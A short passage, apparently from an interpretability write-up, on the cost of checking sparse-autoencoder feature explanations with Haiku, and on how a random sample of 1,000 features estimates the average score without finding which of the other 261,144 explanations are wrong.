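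Checking a random sample is cheaper. Detection on 1,000 features costs about $1 with Haiku at the batch price. The sample gives a good estimate of the dictionary's average score, but it doesn't show which of the other 261,144 explanations are wrong.
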